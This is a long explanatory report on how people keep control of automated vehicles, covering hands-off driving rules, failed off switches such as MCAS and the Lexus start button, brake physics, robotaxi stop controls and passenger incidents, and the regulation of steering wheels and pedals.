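Alerts are still worth having because they wake some drivers, discourage long periods of looking away, and can trigger a stop when nobody responds. A longer lockout might also make drivers supervise better to keep the feature, but the follow-up to Tesla's recall has not yet shown whether it does.

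### The dispute over taking hands off the wheel

In January 2026 a UNECE working party endorsed amendments to Regulation 171 that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, but not elsewhere. The amendments also let the car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation.

The road-safety group ETSC objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) that drivers will supervise less closely, as UNECE also warns. It adds that the main safeguard only checks that the driver is looking ahead, which does not establish that she is ready to act. Frank Mütze, the group's automation specialist, says that having someone monitor a machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second is "a recipe for disaster".

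Regulators answer that the driver is never left unsupervised. UNECE requires the car to monitor the driver, warn her and stop if she does not respond, and it expects her to stay involved and compensate for what the system cannot handle. Manufacturers add that assistance improves safety when people use it properly. Ford told The Wall Street Journal that its technology is safer than unassisted driving "if drivers pay attention". Dnistran, in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, reports that drivers reached one billion hands-free miles in autumn 2026, five years after the system's launch.

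Ford's condition assumes that drivers will pay attention, but the objection is that many will not. The mileage would be more persuasive alongside a reliable count of crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and the NTSB found that the company's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Even a full count would need to be compared with the count for similar cars on the same motorways, because motorways are safer than most roads.

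Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel is a limited safeguard. Autopilot required it, and NHTSA still found hundreds of crashes involving the system. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes detects distraction more directly than a steering-wheel torque sensor, and NTSB considers Ford's combination of the two an improvement on torque sensing alone. A regulator could reasonably prefer hands-off driving with strict gaze monitoring to hands-on driving without it.

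A car can also require the driver to keep hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, as the original Regulation 171 does. A driver whose hands are already on the wheel can feel what the steering is doing and loses no time reaching for it, which matters when the car gives no warning. The main arguments for dropping the hands-on requirement are comfort and the hope that drivers will accept closer monitoring of their eyes in return.

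ETSC also wants an EU agency to investigate crashes involving these systems, because Europe has no central body collecting reports of them. The United States requires manufacturers to report such crashes, but the NTSB considers its database incomplete. Tesla filed about 85 percent of the reports up to December 2025, largely because its cars notify the company automatically, while nine other manufacturers filed fewer than ten each. Europe would introduce hands-off driving with even less evidence than the United States has about how often supervision fails.

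## What happens when the automation will not switch off?

A driver who is watching the road and notices a fault in time may still be unable to switch the automation off. Her command may have to pass through the computer that has failed. The system may stop when she intervenes and then start again. She may not know how to work the switch, or she may switch the system off and find the remaining controls too weak. The best-documented cases involve an airliner and ordinary cars rather than automated driving systems, but an automated car depends on the same kinds of switches, motors and brakes.

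### A brake pedal that needs software

In many hybrid and electric cars, pressing the brake pedal first sends a request to a computer. The computer divides the braking between the electric motor, which slows the car by generating electricity, and the friction brakes. If the computer mishandles the request, the driver can get little braking however hard she presses, unless the car has a backup that bypasses the fault.

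The driver of a two-month-old Volvo XC90 told Carscoops that the brakes "completely failed" on a narrow mountain road in California, a few hours after a software update. The car was in a mode that uses the motor to hold it back on descents, and a dashcam and a data recorder recorded the incident. An earlier notice had said that the fault appeared only after 1 minute 40 seconds of coasting downhill. Volvo recalled the cars, which may have reached customers with the fault because few test drives include such a long descent.

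An off switch can fail in the same way. If the button only sends a message to the main computer and that computer has frozen, nothing acts on the message.

### The trim software that kept coming back

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which lowered the nose when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. It did this by trimming, or tilting, the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS worked while the pilots were flying by hand, so switching off the autopilot did not stop it.

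On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a sensor that misread this angle by about 21 degrees. MCAS relied on that one sensor and trimmed the nose down. The captain pressed a switch that trimmed it back up, but soon after he released the switch, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. The switch overrode MCAS but did not deactivate it. According to a review of the aircraft by the American aviation regulator, FAA (2020), releasing the switch reset MCAS, which could then act again after five seconds, however briefly the pilot had pressed the switch.

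Each activation also moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount from its current position. If a pilot undid only part of that movement, the next activation pushed the stabilizer even further out of position.

The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, according to Anchorage Daily News (2019), and kept the trim between roughly 4.5 and 6.3 units for about five minutes. He then handed over to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. In the last minute, MCAS trimmed the nose down for some 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed it up for about 10, so the setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3. Near the end, the first officer was pulling on the control column with 93 pounds of force, about what it takes to lift 42 kilograms. The crash killed all 189 people on board.

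The pilots had two working cut-out switches within reach that could have turned off the automation by disconnecting the electric trim. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had used them against the same fault and landed safely, but did not report having done so. Neither the flight manual nor the training mentioned MCAS. Indonesia's investigators also faulted the first officer for not following a checklist that could have stopped MCAS.

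Boeing had not tested for this sequence. According to the investigators' findings, which AirInsight reproduces, Boeing's simulator tests never included MCAS moving the stabilizer by the maximum 2.5 degrees. Boeing also did not assess the combined effect of repeated activations. It had assumed that pilots could hold the nose up with the elevator, the hinged surface that the control column moves, but the accumulated trim could overpower the elevator.

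### When the off switch removes the help as well

On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor signal set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and this time the pilots used the cut-out switches. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* reports that the switches stopped MCAS but also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, leaving them only a wheel to turn by hand. The aircraft was flying too fast for them to correct the trim with the wheel. According to The Independent, they then switched the power back on, which allowed MCAS to act again. The crash killed all 157 people on board.

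Investigators disagree about how much the crew could have done. Ethiopia's final report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs from MCAS. The NTSB contested the report within two days. According to FlightGlobal, the NTSB argued that the crew left the engines at high thrust while the aircraft accelerated towards 340 knots, which made the controls too heavy to move. The NTSB also argued that the forces would have stayed manageable if the crew had countered MCAS with the electric trim.

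The NTSB's argument explains why the wheel was so hard to turn. It also shows that the off switch would leave the crew with a flyable aircraft only if they trimmed electrically first and controlled their speed. They had to do this while dealing with several misleading warnings.

Boeing's redesign relied less on what pilots would do. MCAS now compares two sensors, and once it has acted on a high angle, it cannot act again until the angle has returned to low. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabilizer in total, so that pilots can still control the nose with the elevator. A new monitor detects and blocks erroneous stabilizer commands from the flight control computers. The FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

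Unlike an airliner, a car can stop, and its steering does not build up an error that the driver can no longer overpower. But a Level 2 system that stays active during an override could mistake a repair seam in the road for a lane marking and pull towards it again each time the driver relaxes her grip. She could overpower it every time, but she would have to keep correcting the steering until she found the off switch, with far less training than a pilot.

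### Three seconds on a button

Mark Saylor, an off-duty California Highway Patrol officer, was driving a borrowed Lexus ES 350 near San Diego on 28 August 2009 when it would not slow down. His wife, his 13-year-old daughter and his brother-in-law, Chris Lastrella, were with him. Lastrella called the emergency number and said the accelerator had stuck and they had no brakes. The dispatcher asked whether they could turn the car off, but Lastrella did not answer. The car reached the end of the freeway at more than 100 mph and hit another vehicle and then an embankment. All four occupants died.

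The sheriff's department report, which Hill (2009) sent to the federal regulator, concludes that a floor mat had trapped the accelerator. The dealer had fitted a mat made for a larger Lexus and had not clipped it down. Investigators found the pedal melted onto the mat in the wreck. The report adds that the damage prevented them from exploring other causes, including electronic ones, and technicians could not retrieve data from the car's event data recorder.

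Saylor had three ways to stop the car, and each had a serious weakness. NHTSA had tested all of them two years earlier, after complaints about trapped pedals in the same model. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2007) and the test report filed with it describe what happens at full throttle:

- **Braking.** The car used suction from the engine to multiply the force of the driver's foot, and an engine at full throttle produces almost none. Each time the driver released and pressed the pedal, some of the stored suction was lost. Stopping then took more than 150 pounds of force on the pedal instead of 30, and more than 1,000 feet instead of less than 200.
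- **Switching off.** The car had a button instead of a key. While the car was moving, the driver had to hold the button down for three seconds, but the owner's manual did not mention the three seconds.
- **Shifting to neutral.** This disconnects the engine from the wheels. Many owners complained that they could not easily find neutral, because the lever moved through a stepped slot and the "N" stood close to the gate for manual gear changes.

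In normal use, a short press of the button was enough. NHTSA observed that drivers did not know it worked differently once the car was moving, when they had to hold it for three seconds. A frightened driver is likely to press it repeatedly, but short presses would not stop the engine. The Los Angeles Times calculated in *Toyota's runaway-car worries may not stop at floor mats* that a car going 120 mph would travel 528 feet during the required hold.

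A few days before the crash, another customer had borrowed the same Lexus, and the accelerator stuck as he joined a freeway. He pressed the button several times without effect, but he braked hard without pumping the pedal, which slowed the car from over 80 mph to between 25 and 30. He then shifted into neutral and stopped. He told the dealership's receptionist that the mat had probably caused it.

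Saylor may have come close to doing the same. One witness saw the Lexus on the hard shoulder at about 25 mph with its hazard lights on and smoke near the front. Within about a minute, it passed her at 80 to 90 mph. The Los Angeles Times article *Fatal Toyota crash detailed* reports that federal inspectors found discoloured brake discs and other signs of long braking against the 272-horsepower engine. Nobody knows whether Saylor tried to shift into neutral.

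According to the sheriff's report, the events were beyond Saylor's control whatever he did. That seems too strong, since the earlier customer had stopped the car, although that customer's heavy braking may have worn the brakes that Saylor then needed. But Saylor had nearly 20 years of police driving experience. If he could not find the right sequence in time, a manufacturer can hardly expect most drivers to.

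### Brakes against a motor at full power

Working brakes are stronger than a car's motor. Suppose a 2,000 kg electric car is travelling at 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second, and its motor delivers 200 kilowatts. Power divided by speed gives force, so the motor pushes with 8 kilonewtons (kN), and we assume it pushes no harder at lower speeds. Good brakes on a dry road hold the car back with about 16 kN, twice the force of the motor.

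With the motor off, the brakes absorb only the 625 kilojoules, and they stop the car in 625 ÷ 16, or 39 metres. With the motor at full power, half the braking force cancels the motor's push, so the car takes twice the distance to stop and the brakes absorb twice the energy. The table leaves out air resistance.

| Braking force | Motor | What the car does | Heat going into the brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
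| 16 kN | Off | Stops in 39 m | 625 kJ |
| 16 kN | Full power | Stops in 78 m | 1,250 kJ |
| 10 kN | Full power | Stops in 313 m, after 25 s | 3,125 kJ |
| 6 kN | Full power | Speeds up towards 120 km/h | 150 to 200 kJ every second |

When the motor is at full power, moderate braking therefore barely slows the car, and gentle braking does not slow it at all. Both heat the brakes. Holding the car at a steady 90 km/h puts 200 kilojoules into them every second, so in one minute they absorb as much energy as in 19 ordinary stops from that speed. Hot brakes grip less well, so a driver who starts by braking cautiously may have too little braking left when she presses hard. The Lexus's brakes overheated and also lost the suction that assisted them.

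Electric cars have no engine to supply suction, so an electric pump or motor assists their brakes, and it keeps working even when the car is at full power. If the brakes are sound, a driver who presses the brake pedal hard should be able to stop the car.

### Electric cars said to have ignored the brake

When a driver reports that an electric car sped up and that the brakes did nothing, either both systems failed, perhaps because of a shared fault, or the driver was pressing the accelerator. Pressing the wrong pedal feels like brake failure because the car surges, the driver presses harder, and the car surges more. An electric motor responds quickly and makes little noise, which makes the mistake harder to notice in time.

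Official investigators have mostly concluded that drivers pressed the wrong pedal. NHTSA reviewed 246 complaints of sudden acceleration in Teslas and found this error in every case for which it had data, according to The Verge's *Tesla's sudden accelerations were user error, US government says*. It found no evidence that a fault in the pedals, motor controls or brakes had contributed. The agency relied on detailed driving logs, InsideEVs notes.

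A Tesla Model Y killed two people in Guangdong, China, in November 2022. *Tesla Went Haywire in China, Killed Two Bystanders* (Azman, 2022) gives the owner's account that the brakes failed as the driver tried to park. The car then sped off and hit other vehicles before crashing into a shopfront. But InsideEVs later reported that an investigation in March 2023 had blamed the driver for a Tesla accident in China, apparently this one.

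The same article describes a less settled case, in which a British driver said his electric MG ZS would not stop. About three hours later, a roadside mechanic found "pages of faults" on the car's computer. These suggest an electronic problem but don't identify it, and the incident itself may have caused some of the fault codes. MG promised a full inspection. The article does not rule out driver error.

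Driver assistance makes these disputes harder because the automation is now a possible cause of the acceleration, along with the driver and a fault. Notebookcheck's *Tesla debunks deadly FSD incident story as driver hit the gas* (2026) reports that, according to Tesla, the driver in a fatal crash pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. In July Fortune (2026) reported that NHTSA was investigating a Tesla that had hit a house in Texas. The agency had opened 46 such special investigations into Tesla's driver assistance in a decade. Even if investigators confirm that a driver pressed the wrong pedal, they may still want to know whether the car's behaviour made the driver panic.

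Some critics do not accept the logs as conclusive. *How Brakes Can Fail During a Sudden Acceleration Incident* (2024) argues that brakes can seem to fail during such an incident but work normally afterwards, in electric as well as petrol cars. The energy calculation partly supports this, because moderate braking against full power would feel like brake failure and an inspector would later find nothing broken. The calculation doesn't explain why the motor was at full power, or why the logs show a pressed accelerator.

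A log comes from the car's own sensors, so a shared electrical fault could in principle disrupt the driving and also corrupt the log. But investigators can check the log against physical evidence. Braking hard against full power for a minute should heat the brakes enough to cause visible damage, as it did on the Lexus. Undamaged brakes after a long run at full power are strong evidence that nobody was braking hard. A two-second surge in a car park doesn't leave such damage, so arguments about those cases depend mostly on the log.

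The Volvo case is a reason not to dismiss every such complaint. The driver's claim that the brakes had failed was true, and evidence from a dashcam and a separate recorder supported it.

### Building a shut-off that still works

Engineers can give the stop command a path that bypasses the main computer. For example, a switch on the brake pedal can connect directly to the electronics that feed the motor, so that firm braking cuts the motor's power even if the main computer is still commanding it. A second, simpler computer can also monitor the main one. In a common arrangement called a watchdog, the main computer must send a regular signal, and the second computer cuts the motor's power by itself if the signal stops or makes no sense. The two paths need separate power supplies and preferably different software, or one fault could disable both.

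Brake priority means that the brake overrides the accelerator when both pedals are down. It would probably have saved the Saylors, and their car already had most of the equipment it required. In its 2007 tests, NHTSA found that the stability control, which helps a car keep its grip in a bend, briefly closed the throttle while the accelerator was still trapped. Brake assistance quickly returned, but the throttle opened again when the manoeuvre ended. The car's electronics could therefore override a trapped pedal, but Toyota had not programmed them to do so when the driver braked. Toyota's later recall added a system that cuts engine power when both pedals are down. Brake priority does not help a driver who presses only the accelerator.

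Many cars have an electronic parking brake that can also make an emergency stop, which gives the driver a second way to slow the car. In the MG, the driver has to pull up the parking brake switch and hold it. If the parking brake fails, the transmission can engage its parking function. The second brake helps only if the driver knows about it, and InsideEVs could not establish whether the MG's driver did.

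Limits on re-engagement address the fault that defeated the Lion Air crew. The simplest rule is that once a person has switched a system off, only a person may switch it on again. Regulation 157 applies this rule to Level 3 systems. A stricter limit could also make the system warn the driver and disengage after she has corrected the same steering error two or three times. But some systems need to act repeatedly, such as stability control on an icy road. Designers therefore have to distinguish a new hazard from a repeated error. The redesigned MCAS does this by waiting for the angle of attack to return to normal before it can act again.

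A stop control should also work for someone who has never read the manual. But designers deliberately make off switches slow or awkward to prevent accidental presses. That is why Regulation 157 discourages a single tap, and the Lexus button required a long press for much the same reason. The car could accept whatever a frightened person is likely to do, so that a long press and several quick ones both work. It could also respond to the first short press by telling them what to do next. Manufacturers can test this by putting people with no instruction in a simulator, making the car malfunction and counting how many stop it.

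### Off is not the same as safely stopped

An off switch can make a vehicle less safe if it also disables something the operator needs, as the Ethiopian crew's switch did with their powered trim. In a petrol car, stopping the engine removes the power that assists the steering and, after a press or two, the brakes. The driver can still steer and brake, but with more effort. The manual for Saylor's own car, a different Lexus with the same kind of button, included a warning that switching off while driving might cause an accident for this reason. After the crash, Toyota advised owners to try neutral first and to switch the engine off only if that failed. Neutral stops the engine from driving the wheels but leaves it running, so the steering and brakes stay assisted.

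Even so, a driver whose accelerator is trapped and who cannot shift into neutral is better off with the engine stopped. She has to press the brake pedal harder, but the engine is no longer driving the car forward against the brakes. In a car that steers by wire, an off switch must never cut power to the steering at speed.

Switching off automated steering at speed is dangerous if nobody is ready to take over. A car at 130 km/h that points one degree away from its lane drifts sideways about 0.6 metres per second and would typically cross the line in a second and a half. If the motor is cut at that speed, the car could roll for more than two kilometres on a level road. If it does stop, it may be in a live lane without enough power to move away.

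The automation is off once it has stopped giving commands, which can take a fraction of a second. The car is safely stopped only when it is stationary and will stay so, in a place where other traffic is unlikely to hit it and people can get out. Reaching that state takes perhaps half a minute of steering and braking by a person or another system.

An emergency control should first cut the unwanted drive power, and it should keep the steering and brakes powered until the car stops. In a Level 2 car, an attentive driver can then steer and brake, but in a Level 3 car the system has to keep steering until the driver has taken over.

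Nobody can take over a driverless car that has no controls, so its stop button has to request a safe stop. Some robotaxi passengers have been unable to stop their car, and whole fleets have halted in traffic, so a car can cause trouble if it does not stop when requested or if it stops too abruptly. If the system that would carry out the stop is faulty, the passenger depends on a second system that can steer and brake without it.

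## How can a passenger stop a car that has no driver?

A robotaxi passenger has no brake pedal. She can ask the car to pull over, call the company that runs it, or try to open the door. If she asks the car to pull over, it keeps driving until it finds a place to stop.

Some robotaxis still have a steering wheel, but passengers may not use it. Waymo's *In-car features* limits riders to the screens and the seat and window controls. If anyone sits in the driver's seat or touches the wheel, the ride stops, according to PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber*.

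### From the button to the kerb

Suppose the commuter takes a Waymo home through the city and begins to feel sick. She taps "Pull over" in the app or on the in-car screen, where the option sits among the cabin preferences. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's public utilities regulator that includes the company's passenger safety plan, describes what happens next:

- The car confirms the request by sound and on the screen, and tells her that it is looking for a safe spot. She can still cancel.
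- To choose the spot, the car weighs local laws on stopping and parking, the passenger's experience and the effect on traffic. It combines what its sensors detect, such as an open stretch of kerb, with its detailed map.
- Once it has stopped, icons on the roof show other road users that someone is getting out. If a cyclist is approaching as she opens the door, the car warns her.

A support agent may also call to check on her. If she calls first, an agent typically answers within 60 seconds.

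Braking takes little of the time between a passenger's request and the car stopping. From 30 mph, a car braking at a moderate 4 m/s² stops in 3.4 seconds and about 22 metres. If it first spends a minute at that speed looking for a suitable kerb, it travels about 800 metres before braking. A bus lane or a fire hydrant can rule out a place where a taxi driver might still have stopped for ten seconds.

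Waymo uses the same method to choose a stopping place whether a passenger asks to stop, for example because of illness, or the car has to reach a safe state, for example because a sensor has failed. According to Waymo's advice to riders, the car may also stop in the road if it determines that this is safest.

### Three sets of controls

| | Waymo | Tesla Cybercab | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | "Pull over" on the screen or in the app | "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app | "Pull Over" on the screen |
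| First response | The car looks for a place | The car looks for a place | Support staff confirm the request by voice, then the car looks for a place |
| Help in an emergency | On-screen prompt for urgent support | Overhead Stop button, which requests a pull-over and calls support | Overhead call button, which reaches Zoox but not 911 |
| Getting out | Pull the handle twice | Use the screen or lift the door lever | Use the screen once parked, or an emergency handle |

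The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, but it has a Stop button. According to Tesla's *Rider Guide* (2026), the button requests the same roadside stop as the touchscreen, rather than stopping the car immediately, and this may take longer on a highway. The Autopian quotes a similar warning from Tesla's guide for emergency responders that a Cybercab on a highway may take some time to find a place to stop, even with a police car behind it, lights and siren on.

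To make a Cybercab stop in its lane, the passenger has to pull the door lever all the way up. This releases the door mechanically, and opening it makes the car end the trip and stop. At highway speed, the car may look for a place to pull over instead. Tesla's guide warns that using the lever when there is no immediate danger could kill someone. Elsewhere, the guide says the mechanical release is only for a car that has lost power, so a passenger who had read it carefully might hesitate to use the lever in an emergency.

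Engadget's *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* reported that Tesla's first robotaxis, ordinary Model Ys, had separate buttons for pulling over and for stopping in the lane. The Cybercab's lever seems a poor replacement, because a passenger who only wants to stop must also open a door while the car is moving.

A passenger's request to stop a Zoox car goes through support staff. Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) says that staff confirm the request over the car's speakers, and that the car "may not pull over immediately". The conversation catches accidental presses, but it takes time and needs a working connection. The delay is less of a problem for Zoox than for its rivals because its cars drive on slower roads. When Zoox published its *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), they carried passengers only on roads with speed limits of up to 25 mph in San Francisco and 40 mph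 in Foster City.

Passengers also need instructions for opening the doors. A Zoox has two emergency handles, at diagonally opposite corners of the cabin. To get out, the passenger pulls one while pushing the door beside it. After a crash, a flashing red light marks the handle, and the powered doors keep working for about five minutes, until the 12-volt batteries run down. The Cybercab's door lever works without power, but pulling it while the window is fully closed may shatter the window.

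### What the European Union requires

European Union law requires fully automated vehicles to give passengers a way to request a stop. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and of cars that park themselves. Occupants must be able to request a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the vehicle slows to a standstill in the "safest possible place" rather than on the spot, with the same braking limits as under Regulation 157.

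In an emergency, automatic doors must unlock by themselves when it is safe, and passengers must have a way out once the vehicle has stopped. The regulation does not require anything like the Cybercab's lever, which works while the car is moving.

If the manufacturer's safety concept includes a remote operator, the regulation requires that passengers be able to call the operator through an audiovisual link. The operator must have camera views of the cabin and the vehicle's surroundings, and must be able to open a powered door remotely. The operator may ask the vehicle to stop but may not drive it. If the vehicle is designed to work without a remote operator, passengers must still have a way to request a stop, but the regulation does not require that they have someone to call.

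The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026 but did not change the passenger requirements. It mostly adds rules for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. Testers must check that a person inside can override or deactivate the parking system through the car's controls, and that someone outside can do so too. After an intervention from inside, the car follows whatever strategy the manufacturer has declared. The amendment is also a step towards allowing valet-parking cars in unlimited numbers. Other fully automated vehicles are still limited to 1,500 registrations of each type a year, so the passenger rules apply to small fleets for now.

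A button's label can mislead passengers about what the button does. MOIA's *In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center* describes a red "SOS/Stop" button above the seats in the German company's test vehicles. Pressing it connects the passenger to the control centre. For now, a safety driver is also on board to help.

### When the car keeps going

On 9 December 2024 Mike Johns was on his way to Phoenix airport when his Waymo began circling a car park in Scottsdale. News outlets covered his video of the ride in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that he asked whether someone had hacked the car, and that the support agent suspected a "routing issue" but could do little to stop the circling. Johns wondered whether he would have to jump into the driver's seat, according to ABC13's *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025).

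The agent told Johns she could not control the car and asked him to press a button in his app, Face2Face Africa reports. The screens then showed that the car was pausing the ride and finding a spot to pull over. Johns could apparently have stopped the car from his phone all along. He caught his flight, and Waymo refunded him. The company said the ride was delayed by only five minutes. It also said it had dealt with the problem, according to NBC DFW's *Waymo driverless robotaxi sends airport passenger spinning in circles*.

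In November 2026 the British broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson described a Cybercab ride in Texas that he said he could not stop. Potter relays his account in *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride*. Clarkson said the car ran red lights and braked hard for obstacles that were not there. When it reached his destination, it kept driving, with a message that it was searching for a safe place to stop, and passed several spots he thought were fine. Potter includes no reply from Tesla and cautions that this was one passenger's ride.

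The red lights would be a clear driving failure, but the final search for a place to stop is harder to judge. The software may have rejected those spots because of parking rules or traffic behind, or it may have failed to recognise suitable places. The passenger sees the same message on the screen either way. If the car displayed why it had rejected a place and how far away the next one was, she could better decide whether to wait or call for help.

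Elliot Slade was five minutes into a Waymo ride on Highway 101 in San Francisco when the car drove past cones and lights into a work zone and sped up. Highway patrol officers followed, shouting "Stop Waymo", but the car left the zone and continued into a residential area. Estado de Minas' *Passageira fica presa em táxi que dirige sozinho* takes this account from a June 2026 ABC7 television report. Waymo recalled the software of almost 4,000 cars after seven such cases in the San Francisco Bay Area in one day. It said it had found room for improvement around roadworks and voluntarily restricted motorway driving while it made changes.

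A pull-over request might not have helped Slade much. Software that drives a car past cones into a work zone may also stop it in a bad place, and a car stopped among road workers and machinery endangers the workers as well as its passenger.

### When the car stops and the door seems locked

In April 2025, Becky Navarro and her companions filmed themselves in a stationary Waymo in Austin, Texas. Navarro said the car had stopped on the MoPac Expressway and would not move or let them out while other drivers honked. She said it unlocked only after she threatened to go live on TikTok.

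Waymo denied most of this, according to IBTimes UK's *Passengers Say They Were Trapped In Driverless Taxi Stopped Mid-Street*. The company said the passengers had pressed "pull over" and the car had stopped at the side of a 30 mph road with a pavement. It also said that they could have left at any time by pulling the handle twice, and that its staff never unlocked the door remotely.

The car's logs should record where it stopped and how the door opened. Both accounts of the door could be sincere, because the first pull unlocks it and the second opens it. A passenger who pulls once will think that she is locked in, especially if a screen is displaying an instruction to leave. This does not explain another case in Estado de Minas, in which a San Francisco passenger told the support agent that she had already pulled twice. The agent then unlocked the door remotely.

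A car can also try to stop where it is unsafe to get out. In April 2026, a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas missed its exit and looked for a place to pull over on a highway where the passenger estimated that traffic was moving at 80 to 90 mph. A support agent came on the line, but the call dropped within seconds, according to the Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH*.

### Six minutes in San Francisco

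A stop button does not help a passenger whose car has already stopped for an attacker. In January 2026, Doug Fulop was riding home in a Waymo in San Francisco with two other people when a man crossed in front of the car and doubled back. The man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. Griffith reported in The New York Times that the attack lasted about six minutes and that a police report supports Fulop's account.

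The passengers called 911 and Waymo. Support staff told them the company would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be all right with the doors locked. The car drove off only when cheering bystanders distracted the man and he moved away. Waymo called the attack a "rare occurrence" and said its staff had stayed on the phone throughout. Fulop stopped using the service for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the policy changed.

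Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* quotes Waymo's advice that passengers in such situations can call 911 through the app, speak to support, change their destination or ask the car to pull over. Changing the destination does not help while a man is standing in front of the car, and threatened passengers do not want to pull over.

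Another passenger said he felt safe in a similar situation. Five men on electric bicycles surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo in Los Angeles, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. They gave up after about five minutes. He told Griffith that he felt safe partly because the car's cameras were recording the men, and that a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet.

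Griffith notes that a taxi driver would have driven away from Fulop's attacker. But a driver who does that with someone at the bumper may run them over. Software cannot reliably distinguish an attacker from a confused or drunk pedestrian, so if Waymo let its cars push through people, some of those people would be harmless. Reversing away slowly when the road behind is clear would be less dangerous, perhaps after a remote employee has checked the cameras. It would not have helped Sorman-Nilsson, who had men on every side.

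### Stop now or stop somewhere better

Engineers recognised the conflict between these dangers before most robotaxi services opened. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019) recommends an emergency stop for events such as a fire in the cabin, violence between passengers or a collapsing bridge. The car should stop in an "immediately-available" place out of traffic or, if there is none, make a controlled stop in its own lane. It should also respond at once, for instance by slowing down or announcing the stop, so that the passenger knows the request has worked.

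A year later a second industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), acknowledged that companies had not agreed how to balance a passenger's power to intervene against the danger of stopping unexpectedly in traffic. It recommended that every driverless fleet car have an emergency stop "and/or" a call function, according to ANSI (2020), the American standards institute, so a company could provide only a call button. AVSC's director, Edward Straub, compared these controls to the stop and call buttons in a lift. The comparison fits what passengers expect but not the danger, because a car that stops in traffic can be hit from behind.

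The best case for an immediate stop is an emergency inside the cabin, which the passenger may be able to assess much better than the car can. If the seat is on fire, a minute is far too long to search for a legal kerb. The car usually has better information about the traffic behind it, which is a reason not to let a nervous passenger halt it in a fast lane. Stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on is mostly a nuisance on a 30 mph street but can kill on a motorway, so a sensible rule would depend on speed, as the Cybercab's lever does. On slow streets, the rule could also give the car perhaps 20 seconds to find a legal kerb before it stops where it is. Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* already allows for a stop in the lane after a collision.

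To prevent pranks and accidental presses, the 2019 paper also suggests warning labels or a button that needs two motions. A panicking passenger could fail to work such a button, as happened with the Lexus button. The paper does not settle whether a passenger should be able to cancel an emergency stop.

### How often does this happen?

The incidents show what can go wrong but not how often. According to Griffith, Waymo carried out 15 million trips in 2025. If attackers had held up a hundred of them, that would be one trip in 150,000. The real number could be well above or below a hundred, since many passengers never post a video and reporters choose the most striking cases. Waymo's description of such incidents as "rare" is plausible, but the company gave no figure. It could probably publish one, because it keeps a categorised record of every support contact. It could also publish how long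 its cars take to stop after a request, which would be more informative for passengers than any single ride.

The seven work-zone cases at least provide a count. They also show why it is only somewhat reassuring that incidents have been rare so far. The cars share software, so one flaw can affect many of them on the same day.

Crashes are much better documented. Engadget cites Waymo's own figure of 94 percent fewer serious-injury accidents than human drivers, while the insurance institute's figure is 65 percent fewer crashes of all kinds. Neither figure applies to Tesla, given its poor early record in Austin.

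Griffith mentions a 2023 study in which self-driving cars were twice as likely as human drivers to be in rear-end collisions, though Waymo disputes this with its own data. Engadget reports that abrupt braking was the most common cause of injury to people testing automated cars in workplace-injury records that TechCrunch obtained. These findings support the companies' reluctance to let passengers stop a car instantly in traffic.

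A good crash record is no help to a passenger who smells burning or whose companion has stopped breathing.

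## Should a driverless car keep a steering wheel and a brake pedal?

In May 2014 Google unveiled a two-seat prototype with no steering wheel or pedals, only a button to start the trip and another to stop the car in an emergency. Google had earlier lent employees cars that drove themselves on motorways, and cameras in the cars recorded one employee searching the back seat at 65 mph. The company concluded that people would not reliably supervise a car that drove well, and set out to build one that needed no supervision.

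California's testing rules, in force from September 2014, initially ruled out cars without a steering wheel and pedals because they required a person in the driver's seat who could take immediate physical control. Google therefore fitted its prototypes with a removable steering wheel and pedals before testing them in public traffic in 2015. California began to allow testing without a driver in 2018, which left federal vehicle law as the main obstacle to removing these controls.

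### A foot control in federal law

American manufacturers themselves certify that their cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA checks compliance afterwards. Standard 135 requires that the service brakes, the ones a driver uses in ordinary driving, "shall be activated by means of a foot control".

Federal standards are less explicit about the other controls. NHTSA confirmed that no federal standard requires an accelerator pedal, according to Commercial Carrier Journal's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*. Standard 108 calls for turn signals to cancel when the steering wheel turns back, which implies that a car has one.

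In 2016 NHTSA told Google that the car's software could count as its "driver" under several standards. But the braking standard requires a foot control, and NHTSA could not remove that requirement by interpretation, so Google would need an exemption or a change in the rule.

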